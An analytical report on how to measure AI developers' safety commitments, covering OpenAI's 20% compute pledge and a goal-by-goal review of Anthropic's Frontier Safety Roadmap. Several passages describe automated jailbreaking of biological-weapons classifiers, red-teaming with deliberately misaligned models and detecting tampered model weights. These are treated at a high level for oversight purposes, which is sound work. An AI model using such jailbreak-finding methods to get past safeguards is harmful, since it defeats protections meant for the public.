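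That summer, five US senators asked in their *Letter to OpenAI* (2024) whether the company planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources" to AI safety research. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it would keep allocating 20% to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Kwon added that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not one team. In a 1 August post, quoted in an NDTV story with the same title as BNN Bloomberg's, Altman also described the pledge as "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

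OpenAI's account of who was meant to receive the compute had some basis, because its 2023 announcement did expect many teams to contribute. Its account of the purpose was much harder to defend. The pledge was for superintelligence alignment, and the announcement described the new team's work as "in addition to" existing work on the safety of current models, misuse, bias and other risks. "Safety efforts across the entire company" could include all of that. Under the broader description, OpenAI could count the compute it used to make ChatGPT less likely to give harmful answers, which it would have needed anyway.

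Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* reproduces passages from an April 2026 New Yorker article in which four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it had received between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute. One researcher said that most of this was on the company's oldest cluster, "with the worst chips". When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. The New Yorker also reported that researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes.

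The four people may include some of Kahn's sources, so the two reports may not be independent. Together with Leike's statement, they are still strong evidence that the team got a small fraction of what most readers thought OpenAI had promised. They do not settle whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the 1–2% is one team's share and OpenAI says that other teams' work also counts. The four years also end in July 2027, and the company never said how much it would provide before then.

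The pledge was useful to OpenAI long before that deadline. Leike told The New Yorker that the new team was "a pretty effective retention tool". A company can therefore benefit from a loosely worded pledge as soon as it announces one, and put off the argument about what the pledge requires.

### Twenty percent of what?

One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for the first three years and most of the commitment in the last. The wording allows all of these because "compute" can mean a stock of chips or the work those chips do. If OpenAI set aside a fifth of its 2023 chips and kept them running for four years, the team would have a fifth of the 2023 capacity every year. If it instead promised an amount of work equal to a fifth of one year's capacity, it could spread that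 amount over four years.

Both versions of the pledge shrink quickly relative to a growing company. Suppose OpenAI's chips could do 1 unit of work a year when it made the pledge, and its annual compute tripled every year after the first. The tripling is hypothetical.

| Year | Company's compute | Share if safety gets 0.2 a year | Share if safety gets 0.05 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 5% |
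| 2 | 3 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 9 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 27 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| All four | 40 | 2% | 0.5% |

OpenAI's promise, which sounds like a fifth of its compute, comes to 2% of what it uses over the four years, or 0.5% if it spreads a single year's fifth across them. The shares would be larger if compute grew more slowly. If it only doubled each year, the four-year total would be 15 times the first year's compute, and the shares would be 5.3% and 1.3%.

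Even if most of the allocation came in the final year, it would be a small share of that year's compute. If the team received 0.02 units in each of the first three years and the remaining 0.14 in the fourth, the fourth-year allocation would be about 0.5% of that year's compute. The team would also receive it when the four-year project was nearly over.

The senators asked about a much larger commitment, a fifth of everything OpenAI used over the four years. That would be 8 units, ten times the 0.8 that safety would get at 0.2 a year and forty times the smallest amount that fits the original wording. In his letter, Kwon still applied the 20% to compute OpenAI "had secured" by July 2023. Altman left out that limit in his post and referred only to "the computing resources". Someone who read only the senators' question and Altman's answer would reasonably conclude that the promised compute grew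 with the company.

The team existed for less than a year. According to the table, its share during that time should have been near 20% at 0.2 units a year, or 5% at 0.05. If the 1–2% figure is right, the team received less than either. In that case, OpenAI was keeping its promise only if it planned to provide most of the compute later or if other teams contributed a large amount. OpenAI could have settled the question in 2024 by publishing three numbers: the compute it had secured by July 2023, the amount it had since used for superintelligence alignment, and the amount it planned to use each year until 2027.

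### What counts as safety compute

Even with a clear denominator, a developer can change its share substantially by changing what it counts as safety work. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Constantin (2026) reported the company's estimate of the overhead from its new monitoring in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. If a company added 20% overhead to everything it ran, 100 units of ordinary work would need 20 units of monitoring, and monitoring would use a sixth of all its compute. By counting that monitoring as safety work, the company could come close to a 20% safety pledge without running any alignment experiments.

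Monitoring is valuable, and it may well have been the best use of those chips after the incidents of 2026. But it protects people from a company's existing models, while the 2023 pledge was meant to produce the methods that later models will need, and monitoring does little toward that. A developer should report monitoring and research separately, since otherwise an increase in monitoring could hide a cut in research.

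Safety research that also improves products is harder to classify. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI named reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model, as one of its current alignment techniques. The technique also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. Suppose a developer spends 5% of its compute on work that only a safety team would want, 15% on work that serves both safety and products, and the rest on other work. It can honestly report a safety share of either 5% or 20%.

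Disagreements about OpenAI's current effort partly depend on this choice. An OpenAI researcher who writes as roon, and who says he is on the alignment team, described the effort in 2026 as "one of the largest and most compute rich research programs at OpenAI". Mowshowitz, who quotes him, considers most of the team's work worthwhile but calls it "mundane alignment", meaning it mainly helps with existing models and those coming soon. He does not think it is a viable route to aligning superintelligence. Both could be right, since OpenAI may be spending heavily on alignment in the broad sense and very little on the problem it named in 2023.

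The developer has to decide whether to measure safety research as a share of all its compute or only of the compute used for research and training. Suppose a company has 100 units, of which 60 serve customers and 40 go to research, including 4 to safety research. Safety gets 4% of all compute and 10% of research compute. If customer demand doubles and the company buys chips to meet it, safety's share of all compute falls to 2.5%, although safety research still has 4 units. Research compute is therefore the better denominator for a promise about research. But it has to include the *inference* (running finished models) that AI agents use when they do research. Otherwise, a company could leave a growing part of its capability work out of the calculation.

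Chips also differ in quality, as the complaint about OpenAI's oldest cluster illustrates. If safety researchers get 6% of a company's chips, but theirs are a third as fast as the others, they can do only about 2% of the company's computing. Some experiments on large models may be impossible on the older chips, however many the team has. A pledge should at least adjust for chip speed.

A developer that reports its best month can make a small effort look large. If safety research gets 20% of compute in one month and 2% in the other eleven, the average for the year is 3.5%. Annual averages can also mislead, because a company could provide nearly all of the year's safety compute in December, when researchers would have little time to plan good experiments. A quarterly minimum largely avoids both problems, and OpenAI's budgeting cycle suggests that companies could measure it without much extra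 work.

### Counting the people

Staff shares look easier to measure than compute shares because outsiders can count the names on safety papers and the job titles on professional networking sites. These counts miss researchers who publish nothing, and they depend on how a company labels its teams. After the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team quit, the company moved the team's researchers into its wider research arm. A count of the team's members would have fallen from about 25 to zero, even if they had all continued with the same project.

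The change might also have been good for safety, as Holmes suggested in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* while agreeing that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model may have more influence on it than a separate team would, but they may also spend more of their time on product work. A headcount cannot distinguish between these outcomes, so a developer should report the time people spend on listed projects, whatever team they belong to.

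Anthropic's reassignments in November 2026 are the most important recent evidence about staff. Mathur reported that by the time the company delayed its next pretraining run, it had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was then moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical team leaders.

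The reassignment is better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than hiring the same number of new staff would have been, because it took people away from capability teams, which new hiring can leave untouched. Anthropic also did this when new shareholders had reason to want faster product releases. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* noted that the reassignment came about two weeks after the company's stock-market debut.

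However, the move may have taken less away from other work than it seems. Pretraining engineers have less to do while pretraining is on hold, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* described the staff changes as part of how Anthropic was using the extra six weeks. The announcement would sound the same whether the staff moved for six weeks or for a year, but the amount of safety work would differ. If 100 people work on safety for six weeks and then return to their old teams, they contribute 600 person-weeks, or about 11.5 person-years. If they stay for a year, they contribute nearly nine times as much.

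"More than 100" is also hard to interpret without the size of the technical staff. Moving 100 people would raise the safety share by 10 percentage points in a staff of 1,000, but by 2.5 points in a staff of 4,000. To make the reassignment a usable progress indicator, Anthropic would have to publish the size of its technical staff and the share of staff time that went to safety before the move, then update both figures every quarter. Outsiders could then see in the spring of 2027 whether the people had stayed in safety work.

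Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so its annual accounts are an obvious place to publish such figures. US accounting rules require companies to report their total spending on research and development, but not how much of it went to safety. If Anthropic chose to add a safety line to the notes in its accounts, its auditor would have to check the figure and would need a definition of safety work to do so. Investors might be able to sue if the figure were false.

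Staff shares will become less informative as AI does more of the research. Suppose a fifth of a company's researchers work on safety, and the company uses agents as heavily as OpenAI did in August 2026, with 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but assigns all the agents to capability work. If an agent-workday were worth as much as a human one, which is doubtful, about 5% of the company's research labour would go to safety, although safety staff would still make up 20% of its researchers.

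### A tighter pledge

A developer could avoid most of these disputes by settling the definitions in advance. The following pledge settles them for alignment research and *control* research, which develops ways to prevent serious harm even from a misaligned model. The percentages are invented.

> In every quarter of 2027 and 2028, we will give alignment and control research at least 10% of the compute we use for research and training, including the compute our AI agents use, and at least 15% of our technical staff's working hours. We will adjust chip-hours for chip speed. We will not count monitoring of deployed models or pre-release testing, and we will count only half the compute and hours spent on projects that a product team has also requested. An outside auditor will classify each project before it starts and publish both shares, with the totals used to calculate them, within 45 days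 of the end of the quarter. If we fall short, we will not start a new pretraining run until we have made up the shortfall.

The promised share applies to each quarter's compute, so safety researchers get more chips as the company grows. Staff time is counted in hours rather than people, so an engineer who joins a safety project for six weeks adds six weeks to the total. The auditor classifies projects before they start so that the company cannot relabel other work as safety at the end of a quarter in which it fell short. Publishing the totals lets readers recalculate the shares under another definition.

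Some loopholes remain. Counting mixed projects at half weight is arbitrary, and product managers could avoid leaving a request on file by asking for things in conversation. A researcher might describe an ordinary capability project as a step towards automated alignment research, and the auditor might not know enough to object. Publishing a short description of each project would help, though the company would want to keep some projects secret.

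The pledge could also reserve more compute than a safety team can use well. If a company's compute triples every year, so does the minimum for safety, and a team that cannot find enough good experiments may run bad ones. Murati might have had a problem like this in mind when she called 20% unrealistic, but it does not explain what happened at OpenAI, where the team was asking for compute and not getting it. A developer that worries about waste could let outside safety researchers use whatever compute its own staff do not need, and count that use towards the minimum.

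### Are minimum shares worth having?

In 2023, a group that included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, the largest share that prominent researchers have proposed. The figure is easy to remember and roughly reflects the idea that safety should get an effort comparable to capabilities. But it would be very demanding if safety research were defined narrowly. A company with an annual research budget of $30 billion would have to spend $10 billion on it, enough to employ 10,000 researchers at $1 million each.

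No company trying to spend a third of its budget on safety and ethical use could quickly hire enough good alignment researchers. It would put most of the money into compute or reclassify existing work as safety. The term "ethical use" is broad enough to make reclassification easy. A company that already spends 5% on alignment research and 25% on monitoring, product testing, content filters and legal compliance needs to relabel only a few more projects to reach a third. Reviewers would then spend their time arguing about categories, while the share spent on alignment research might still be 5%.

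The strongest argument for a fixed minimum is its effect inside the company. Safety teams have to argue for chips every quarter against groups that can point to customers and revenue. Kahn's sources said that once Sutskever had gone, nobody on the Superalignment team had enough influence to secure its share. A fixed minimum would have made the team less dependent on one senior person staying in favour, and would have taken little of OpenAI's management time. Williams and Freund's suggestion of minimum staffing for each of Anthropic's roadmap goals has the same advantage.

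For outsiders, though, a minimum share has the same limit as most input goals. Missing it is a warning, but meeting it is only weak evidence that the plan is working. Delivering the compute in its 20% pledge would not have shown that OpenAI was close to solving alignment, but outsiders learned a good deal about the company's priorities from reports that it had not delivered it.

A commitment to spend a small minimum share on safety research, narrowly defined, is more useful than a commitment to spend a third of the budget under a loose definition. Relabelling other work as safety research matters less when an auditor has a short list of eligible projects, and a developer is more likely to keep a smaller commitment. The developer should still set separate milestones for what the research achieves.

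The rejected requests at OpenAI suggest another indicator that would be easy to collect. A developer could publish the share of its safety researchers' compute requests that it granted each quarter, next to the same figure for its other research teams. Researchers might inflate their requests or stop making ones they expected to lose, so the figure would need some interpretation. But if OpenAI had published it from July 2023, outsiders could have seen the Superalignment team's difficulty getting compute while the team still existed.

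## Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, goal by goal

Anthropic has published the most detailed record of a developer setting and grading its own safety milestones. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap is a web page of dated goals in four areas: security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. The company set the first goals on 19 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which requires the roadmap, took effect five days later and ended the company's earlier pledge to pause development.

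The roadmap's goals are not binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress on them. It publishes them partly to put pressure on itself, because the work needs several departments to cooperate and can be, in the policy's words, "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The board, all full-time employees and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, see the complete roadmap. Anthropic says it redacts the public version to protect its intellectual property and to keep attackers from learning too much about its defences. It records changes in a dated log and keeps the wording of former goals in an archive.

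Anthropic hopes other developers will publish their own goals, but none appears to have published any with target dates, a log of changes and a result for each goal. OpenAI's target dates for building an AI research intern and an AI researcher come closest, but those are capability goals.

### Twelve goals and their outcomes

The roadmap began with eight goals. In April, Anthropic replaced the goal of launching security research projects with a goal for each of the two projects it had chosen. In October, it added two policy goals, bringing the total to twelve, including the replaced goal. By 19 October, Anthropic considered six of them met and had retired one, leaving five open.

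| Goal | Original wording | Target | Stated test | Changes | Outcome, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch "moonshot" security research | "selected and begun 1-3 project(s)" | 1 April 2026 | One to three projects under way, each with further goals and timelines | None | Met by 2 April, with two projects |
| Data retention | "write a comprehensive internal report" | 1 April 2026 | A finished report, then a new goal or notice of none within six weeks | None | Met; no new goal |
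| Roadmap for policymakers | "a set of ambitious policy proposals" | 1 July 2026 | Publication | None | Met by a framework dated June |
| Secure research environment, Phase 1 | "an inventory of needed components and preliminary analysis of costs and timelines" | 15 May 2026 | The inventory and analysis, then a decision on next steps within two weeks | Target moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
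| Provable inference | "develop a prototype" | 30 September 2026 | A prototype that ties a model's outputs to specific weights | Renamed "inference verification" | Met |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | "make these measures more complete and systematic" | 1 October 2026 | Several, covering training data, alignment assessments and red-teaming | Deadline for updating the public Constitution reworded in July | Retired on 19 October |
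| Internal red-teaming | "matches or exceeds the current collective abilities" of bug bounty participants | 1 January 2027 | Internal findings "more substantial in aggregate" than the bounty's | None | Met on 6 October |
| Automated attack investigations | "effective investigations with minimal or no human involvement" | 1 January 2027 | As worded, at first for cyber attacks on some products | None | Open |
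| "Eyes on everything" | "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities" | 1 January 2027 | The records, and AI that searches them for threats | None | Open |
| "Leveling up across the board" | "achieve a strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | A "strong majority" of the list | Two areas added in October | Open |
| Proposal on embedded evaluators | "develop and publish a policy proposal" | 15 December 2026 | A published proposal covering evaluators' funding, access and independence | New in October | Open |
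| Framework on the pace of AI | "either publish a proposal or publish an explanation" | 15 January 2027 | Either document | New in October | Open |

Anthropic considers six of its goals met. Four of them required only a document, a plan or the start of a project, while the red-teaming and provable inference goals required the company to build something that worked.

### Beating the bug bounty

Of the goals Anthropic has closed, the one for internal red-teaming had the clearest test. Anthropic screens its models' conversations with classifiers, separate programs that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The goal was an internal method that could find ways past these classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of people in Anthropic's bug bounty.

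Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with the bounties the company ran between 20 April and 11 September 2026. The system attempted the same eight bounty questions against three generations of the biological weapons classifiers. Across the 24 pairs of question and classifier, it did better than the best human submission on 23 and tied on one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months. Anthropic had only moderate confidence in this goal but finished 12 weeks ahead of its target date.

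This result is unlikely to be luck. The 24 pairs are not independent, because a method that beats one generation of a classifier on a question will probably beat the next. But the system tied only one pair, so it came out ahead on all eight questions. If it were no better than the best human, and the questions were independent, the chance of that would be 1/2⁸, or about 0.4%.

It is less clear what counts as a win, because Anthropic does not explain in its log who scored the jailbreaks or how. Comparing the system with the best human submission also measures the strength of the best attack and ignores how many different attacks each side found. If the bounty participants found six distinct jailbreaks for a question and the system found a seventh that extracted a fuller answer, the system would win, but a developer that fixed only the seventh could leave the other six working. Anthropic did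 judge the system's findings more substantial "in aggregate", so it may have considered their variety, but it has published only the results of the 24 comparisons.

The comparison was also narrower than the goal, which covered chemical as well as biological weapons. The system would be less impressive if its builders had used the eight questions or the winning human submissions to develop it. Anthropic plans to publish a longer account, and could resolve most of these uncertainties by including the scoring rules, the number of distinct jailbreaks each side found, and the results on questions that were new to the system.

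Even a complete success would not show that the classifiers had become harder to defeat. Finding weaknesses within two days helps Anthropic fix them, but an attacker with a comparable model might find them just as fast. If Anthropic published how long its system took to defeat each of the three generations of classifiers, outsiders could see whether the newer ones lasted longer.

### Isolated networks and signed outputs

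Anthropic's "moonshots" are research projects on defending against the world's best-resourced attackers. In February, the company listed seven candidates, including continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles and a system in which even its own researchers could not access the raw model weights. It began two projects.

One was a small simulation of how Anthropic's research would work under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few controlled remote connections and matching physical protections. The aim was to learn what this would require and how much it would slow people down. Phase 1 required only an inventory of components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, due on 15 May.

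On 5 May, Anthropic moved the Phase 1 date to 30 September so that the same people could work on "leveling up", its broader programme of security improvements. It had also become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. Moving the staff may have been the right decision, since ordinary weaknesses are often the easiest way into a company. But outsiders cannot tell whether the move sped up the broader programme, because that programme's target date is still July 2027 and the log does not show how many of the listed improvements Anthropic has finished. The page also gave the new Phase 1 date as 15 September until 29 July, when Anthropic corrected it and called it a typo.

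In October, Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project. It had written the inventory, examined the systems that would take longest to change, and run workloads in prototype environments to test how much they reduced productivity. This work went beyond an inventory and a preliminary analysis. The company had also begun putting the controls into production and planned to run models in isolated environments soon, despite its doubts in May.

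However, Anthropic had not focused on the physical security part of Phase 1, "in favor of other work". On the same day, it added physical security at its data centres to the "leveling up" list, which is due nine months after Phase 1 was due. The two pieces of work are not identical, but the later one may include some of what Anthropic left out of Phase 1.

Anthropic has not published how much isolation reduced productivity, which was one of the main things the simulation was meant to measure. If isolation reduces researchers' output by 5%, governments could reasonably ask every leading developer to adopt it, but if the reduction is 50%, hardly any company would do so voluntarily. A rounded figure would help policymakers without telling a thief much.

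The second project addressed the risk that an intruder might modify a model after training, either to sabotage Anthropic's work or to make the model serve the intruder's ends. Staff would be more likely to notice if they could check which weights had produced each output. A digital signature alone can show that nobody altered an output after it was signed, but not that the right model produced it. Showing that requires a further check, such as rerunning a sample of requests on a trusted copy of the weights and comparing the answers.

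Anthropic says its prototype runs on production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. The company also began signing all of its internal token traffic, which has revealed one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". Finding this glitch is reasonable evidence that the signatures can catch accidental faults, but an attacker who knew about them would try to avoid detection.

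Anthropic now calls the project "inference verification" because it thinks "provable inference" suggests too narrow an approach. The new name fits a method that gives high assurance without a proof, but readers then need to know how high that assurance is. To measure it, Anthropic could have a red team secretly substitute altered weights at random times and publish the share of substitutions the system caught within a day.

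### The data retention report

Some of Anthropic's customers have "zero data retention", meaning the company does not keep their conversations. This protects confidential information but makes it harder to notice someone misusing a model over many sessions. Anthropic wanted clearer principles for who should get this arrangement and how to keep it safe as models improve.

Anthropic finished an internal report on 29 March, three days early. In its summary of the goal, it had said it would "set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals" based on this analysis, but the goal's detailed text allowed it to announce that it would set none. It announced this on 5 May, within the six weeks it had given itself. It said it was undertaking a major project to improve data retention for certain future models, and that "other internal processes" would put enough pressure on staff to complete the project.

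Anthropic kept to the detailed wording, but outsiders learned almost nothing about data retention because they cannot read the report and the project that followed has no public date. The company may be right that it did not need another roadmap goal to get the work done. But a public goal, unlike an internal process, also lets outsiders see whether the work is happening. Anthropic promised to publish its thinking on the project, which would at least tell customers and researchers what principles it had settled on.

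### The retired alignment goal

The roadmap's only alignment goal concerned Claude's Constitution, the document describing the character and principles Anthropic wants Claude models to have. The company promised to make its methods for training and testing models against the Constitution more systematic by 1 October, and it retired the goal on 19 October.

| What Anthropic said it would do | What it reported in October |
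|---|---|
| Keep the public Constitution in line with the one it trains on | It had done so |
| Check a representative sample of training data and rewards against the Constitution | It ran the check at first, then stopped doing so routinely |
| Use interpretability to learn more than behavioural tests can show | Interpretability evidence appears in all recent system cards, the reports published with new models |
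| "Thoroughly red-team our alignment arguments" | It had done this "not as extensively as we had intended" |
| Audit significantly more capable models | It reports results for "all assessed models" |

Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the shortfall in its red-teaming. This part of the goal mostly meant building deliberately misaligned models and checking whether the company's assessments would expose them. In February, Anthropic wrote that its exercises so far were too limited to count as thorough. It then ran fewer than it had planned, so it probably missed this part of the goal by its own standard. The exercises it did run gave only moderate support to its safety argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concluded from experience with such models that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment was "somewhat unlikely". The company needed other evidence to reach its overall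 judgement of "very unlikely".

The check on training data is harder to assess. Anthropic stopped running it routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and a recent repeat also found nothing. The data may have been clean, or the check may have been bad at finding problems. Anthropic could have distinguished between these explanations by planting examples in the sample that conflict with the Constitution. If it had planted 20 independent examples and the check had found them all, the company could have concluded with 95% confidence that the check catches at least 86% of conflicts of that kind. That result would have made it easier to defend dropping the check to save effort.

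Two of the other results are less informative than they look. Interpretability evidence could appear in every system card without adding anything to what behavioural tests show, and Anthropic does not say what the evidence added. The phrase "all assessed models" does not make clear whether the company assessed every model the goal covered.

Anthropic says it has retired the goal "in its current form" while it considers which alignment goals would be most effective. Reconsidering is reasonable because nobody has a reliable measure of alignment, and the goal was worded so loosely that a company wanting a clean record could have declared it met. But Anthropic announced the retirement 18 days after the target date, when it could already have reported which parts of the goal it had met and which it had missed.

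Anthropic has not replaced it with a dated alignment goal. The company says it will publish more of its thinking, but gives no date. Until then, it promises at least to update the public Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. The "eyes on everything" goal is related, because Anthropic would use its records to look for worrying behaviour by AI systems as well as staff. This could help it detect a misaligned model, but not align it.

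Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy still lists alignment assessments that use interpretability and red-teaming among the company's plans for models that can automate research. The roadmap had added a date to this plan. Anthropic could partly replace that date by setting a deadline for its reflection, such as "we will publish new alignment goals by 1 March 2027".

### How many goals could an outsider grade?

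All seven goals Anthropic has closed specified a result and a target date, but none specified an outside judge or a consequence for falling short. They differed in the remaining three parts of a checkable promise: the measure, the pass mark and the evidence the public would see.

| Closed goal | Measure | Pass mark | Evidence promised to the public | Could an outsider grade it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
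| Launch security research | Number of projects begun | One | The projects' goals and timelines | Partly |
| Data retention | Whether the report and follow-up exist | Both on time | The new goal or announcement | Partly |
| Roadmap for policymakers | None beyond publication | "Ambitious" | The proposals | Yes |
| Secure research environment | Whether the inventory and analysis exist | None for quality | None | No |
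| Provable inference | Whether a prototype exists | None for reliability | None | No |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | Different for each part | 90 days for one part, vague for the rest | The Constitution, system cards and Risk Reports | Partly |
| Internal red-teaming | Comparison with the bug bounty | "More substantial in aggregate" | None | No |

Outsiders could fully grade only one goal, the roadmap for policymakers. They could partly grade three others. For example, they could see the two security projects appear on the Frontier Safety Roadmap in April, but had to trust Anthropic that work on them had begun. For the last three goals, they depended entirely on the company's account.

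In October, Anthropic added two policy goals that each require a public document by a stated day, so anyone can grade them. That brings the number of goals anyone can grade to three out of twelve. The other three open goals concern Anthropic's own records, security and investigations. However precisely Anthropic defines success on them, outsiders will need an account from the company or somebody with access to know whether it succeeded.

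All three goals that outsiders can grade are therefore promises to publish something about policy. Outsiders learn little about the technical side of a safety plan from whether such promises are kept, because a company whose alignment research was going badly could still write a good proposal for legislators. They can, however, judge the quality of the published work for themselves. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which the company counts as its roadmap for policymakers, sets out what governments should do "in the near term". The original July goal had described requirements that would become stricter as risks grew, possibly until they resembled the regulation of nuclear energy. By October, Anthropic was planning a further proposal because its framework focused on blocking or deterring dangerous deployments and did not directly address the speed of development. Readers can compare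 the framework with the July goal and decide how much of the goal Anthropic had met.

Red-teaming is the most disappointing entry in the table because the goal included a real comparison. Anthropic could have made it much easier to grade by promising in February to publish the report and have one experienced bug bounty participant check the scores. The same two additions would help with most of the open goals. For "leveling up", the company would also need to state how many items are on the list and what share counts as a "strong majority". Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell how adding two areas in October changed the target. For example, if the list had 40 items and a strong majority meant 75%, Anthropic would have to complete 30 items, and adding ten items to the list would raise that to 38.

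### The calendar before early 2027

Anthropic expects to have accomplished most of its goals by the time AI can automate the work of top research teams, which it considers plausible from early 2027. On 19 October, it retired the goal covering consistent alignment audits and other ways of upholding the Constitution, but still listed these among its examples of the goals it expects to accomplish by then.

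The examples also include automated investigations and "eyes on everything", both due on 1 January 2027. If Anthropic meets that date, both will be ready only at the start of the period in which it thinks the capability could arrive. "Leveling up" is due on 1 July, so Anthropic could have AI that automates research several months before it finishes its main programme of security improvements.

The threshold may have come even sooner. Under its policy, Anthropic will consider the threshold met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. In the second, AI capabilities improve, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI. The second case also requires that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and that the trend seems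 likely to accelerate further.

METR's study, published on 5 November, is relevant to the second case because it found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote that, from her reading of the study and the policy, the threshold "has already been crossed". The speedup estimate is uncertain, ranging from roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic officially decides whether the threshold has been crossed. But if Cotra is right, it was crossed at least eight weeks before the January target dates and almost eight months before the July one.

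The roadmap has no condition that would move any of its target dates earlier if the capability arrives early. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, promised a report "in the coming weeks" on how fast AI is progressing at the company and where the company stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That report would be a natural place for Anthropic to say whether it thinks it has crossed the threshold and, if so, which goals were unfinished at the time.

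On 24 November, the newest entry in the roadmap's log was still the one from 19 October. Anthropic had made at least one important safety decision in the meantime without recording it there. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic told investors, in a share prospectus filed on 26 October, that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month. The roadmap sets goals for protections and policy, so it did not have to include a training schedule. But Amodei described the delay and related measures in his November essay and wrote that Anthropic hoped "to formalize" these steps over time, which it could do by adding them to the roadmap with dates and tests.

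### A public log or a self-graded one?

The case for the roadmap rests largely on Anthropic's disclosures in its log, where the company reported that it had moved a date, left out physical security and done less red-teaming than intended. Outsiders could have noticed the changed date by comparing copies of the page, but they probably wouldn't have learned about the other two. A company interested only in appearances would not have disclosed those two. Holden Karnofsky's hope that achievable public goals would motivate staff better than unreachable ones also has some support, since Anthropic beat its most demanding technical target by 12 weeks. But outsiders can't tell whether it would have built the red-teaming system just as quickly without a public goal.

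Mowshowitz read the roadmap in April, when Anthropic had reported on only two goals. He thought it had "some good details" and made parts of the policy more concrete, but described it as mostly high-level, with aspirational goals on long timelines. He called automated research the big thing coming and thought the plan for it seemed "largely to be to wing it".

The record since April supports some of this criticism. Anthropic moved the Phase 1 date when it became inconvenient and retired the alignment goal when it fell due. It has labeled closed goals "completed" or "retired", but never "missed". A stricter grader would say that Anthropic met five of the seven closed goals roughly on time, met one four and a half months late with a part left out, and missed part of another. That is a respectable result for goals that were meant to be ambitious, and reporting it this way would have done Anthropic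 little harm.

The public currently has only Anthropic's word for the grades. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could make them more credible without publishing anything secret. It receives the unredacted roadmap and already contributes a closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, the company's annual assessment of its own progress. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith", referring to the company's progress. The Trust could add a sentence on each closed goal, saying whether it had seen the evidence and whether it agreed with the grade. This would not be an independent audit, because the Trust is part of Anthropic's governance.

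## Meeting a milestone without making progress

If the Trust confirmed Anthropic's grades, outsiders would know that the company had met its goals as written, but not whether meeting them had made its models safer. A developer can meet a milestone as worded without making progress, depending on what it promises, how it runs the test and which results it publishes. This is often unintentional, because people who want to succeed tend to choose goals they can reach and tests that suit their methods, so careful drafting helps honest developers too.

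### Nearly finished goals and promised documents

The simplest way to meet a milestone without making progress is to promise something already done or nearly done. Suppose a company's filter already stops 97% of jailbreaks in internal tests, and the company promises to reach 95% by December. The promise has a measure, a pass mark and a date, but keeping it would show almost nothing about progress, because the company has already met the target. Outsiders cannot see this without knowing the starting point. The remedy is for the developer to publish a baseline, measured in the same way as the goal, on the day it sets the goal, which would deter most companies from choosing targets below their current performance.

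A vague goal can be ambitious on one reading and nearly met on another. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's staff disagreed about what the security standard in its earlier policy required. Some thought that even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access to the model weights had to be unable to steal them, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky believes Anthropic probably met this weaker standard even without its most prominent new measure, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. A baseline listing the kinds of attackers the company could already stop would have shown how much work each reading required.

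When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it wrote that it could have defined the safeguards for later capability levels "in ways that made compliance easy to achieve", but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit.

A developer can also promise a document when a result is needed. For example, it can meet a deadline for writing a plan to test its monitoring system even if the system does not work. Several of the roadmap goals that Anthropic counts as met were of this kind. Stelling and colleagues found that companies across the industry similarly tend to commit to "developing" safeguards instead of specifying them in advance.

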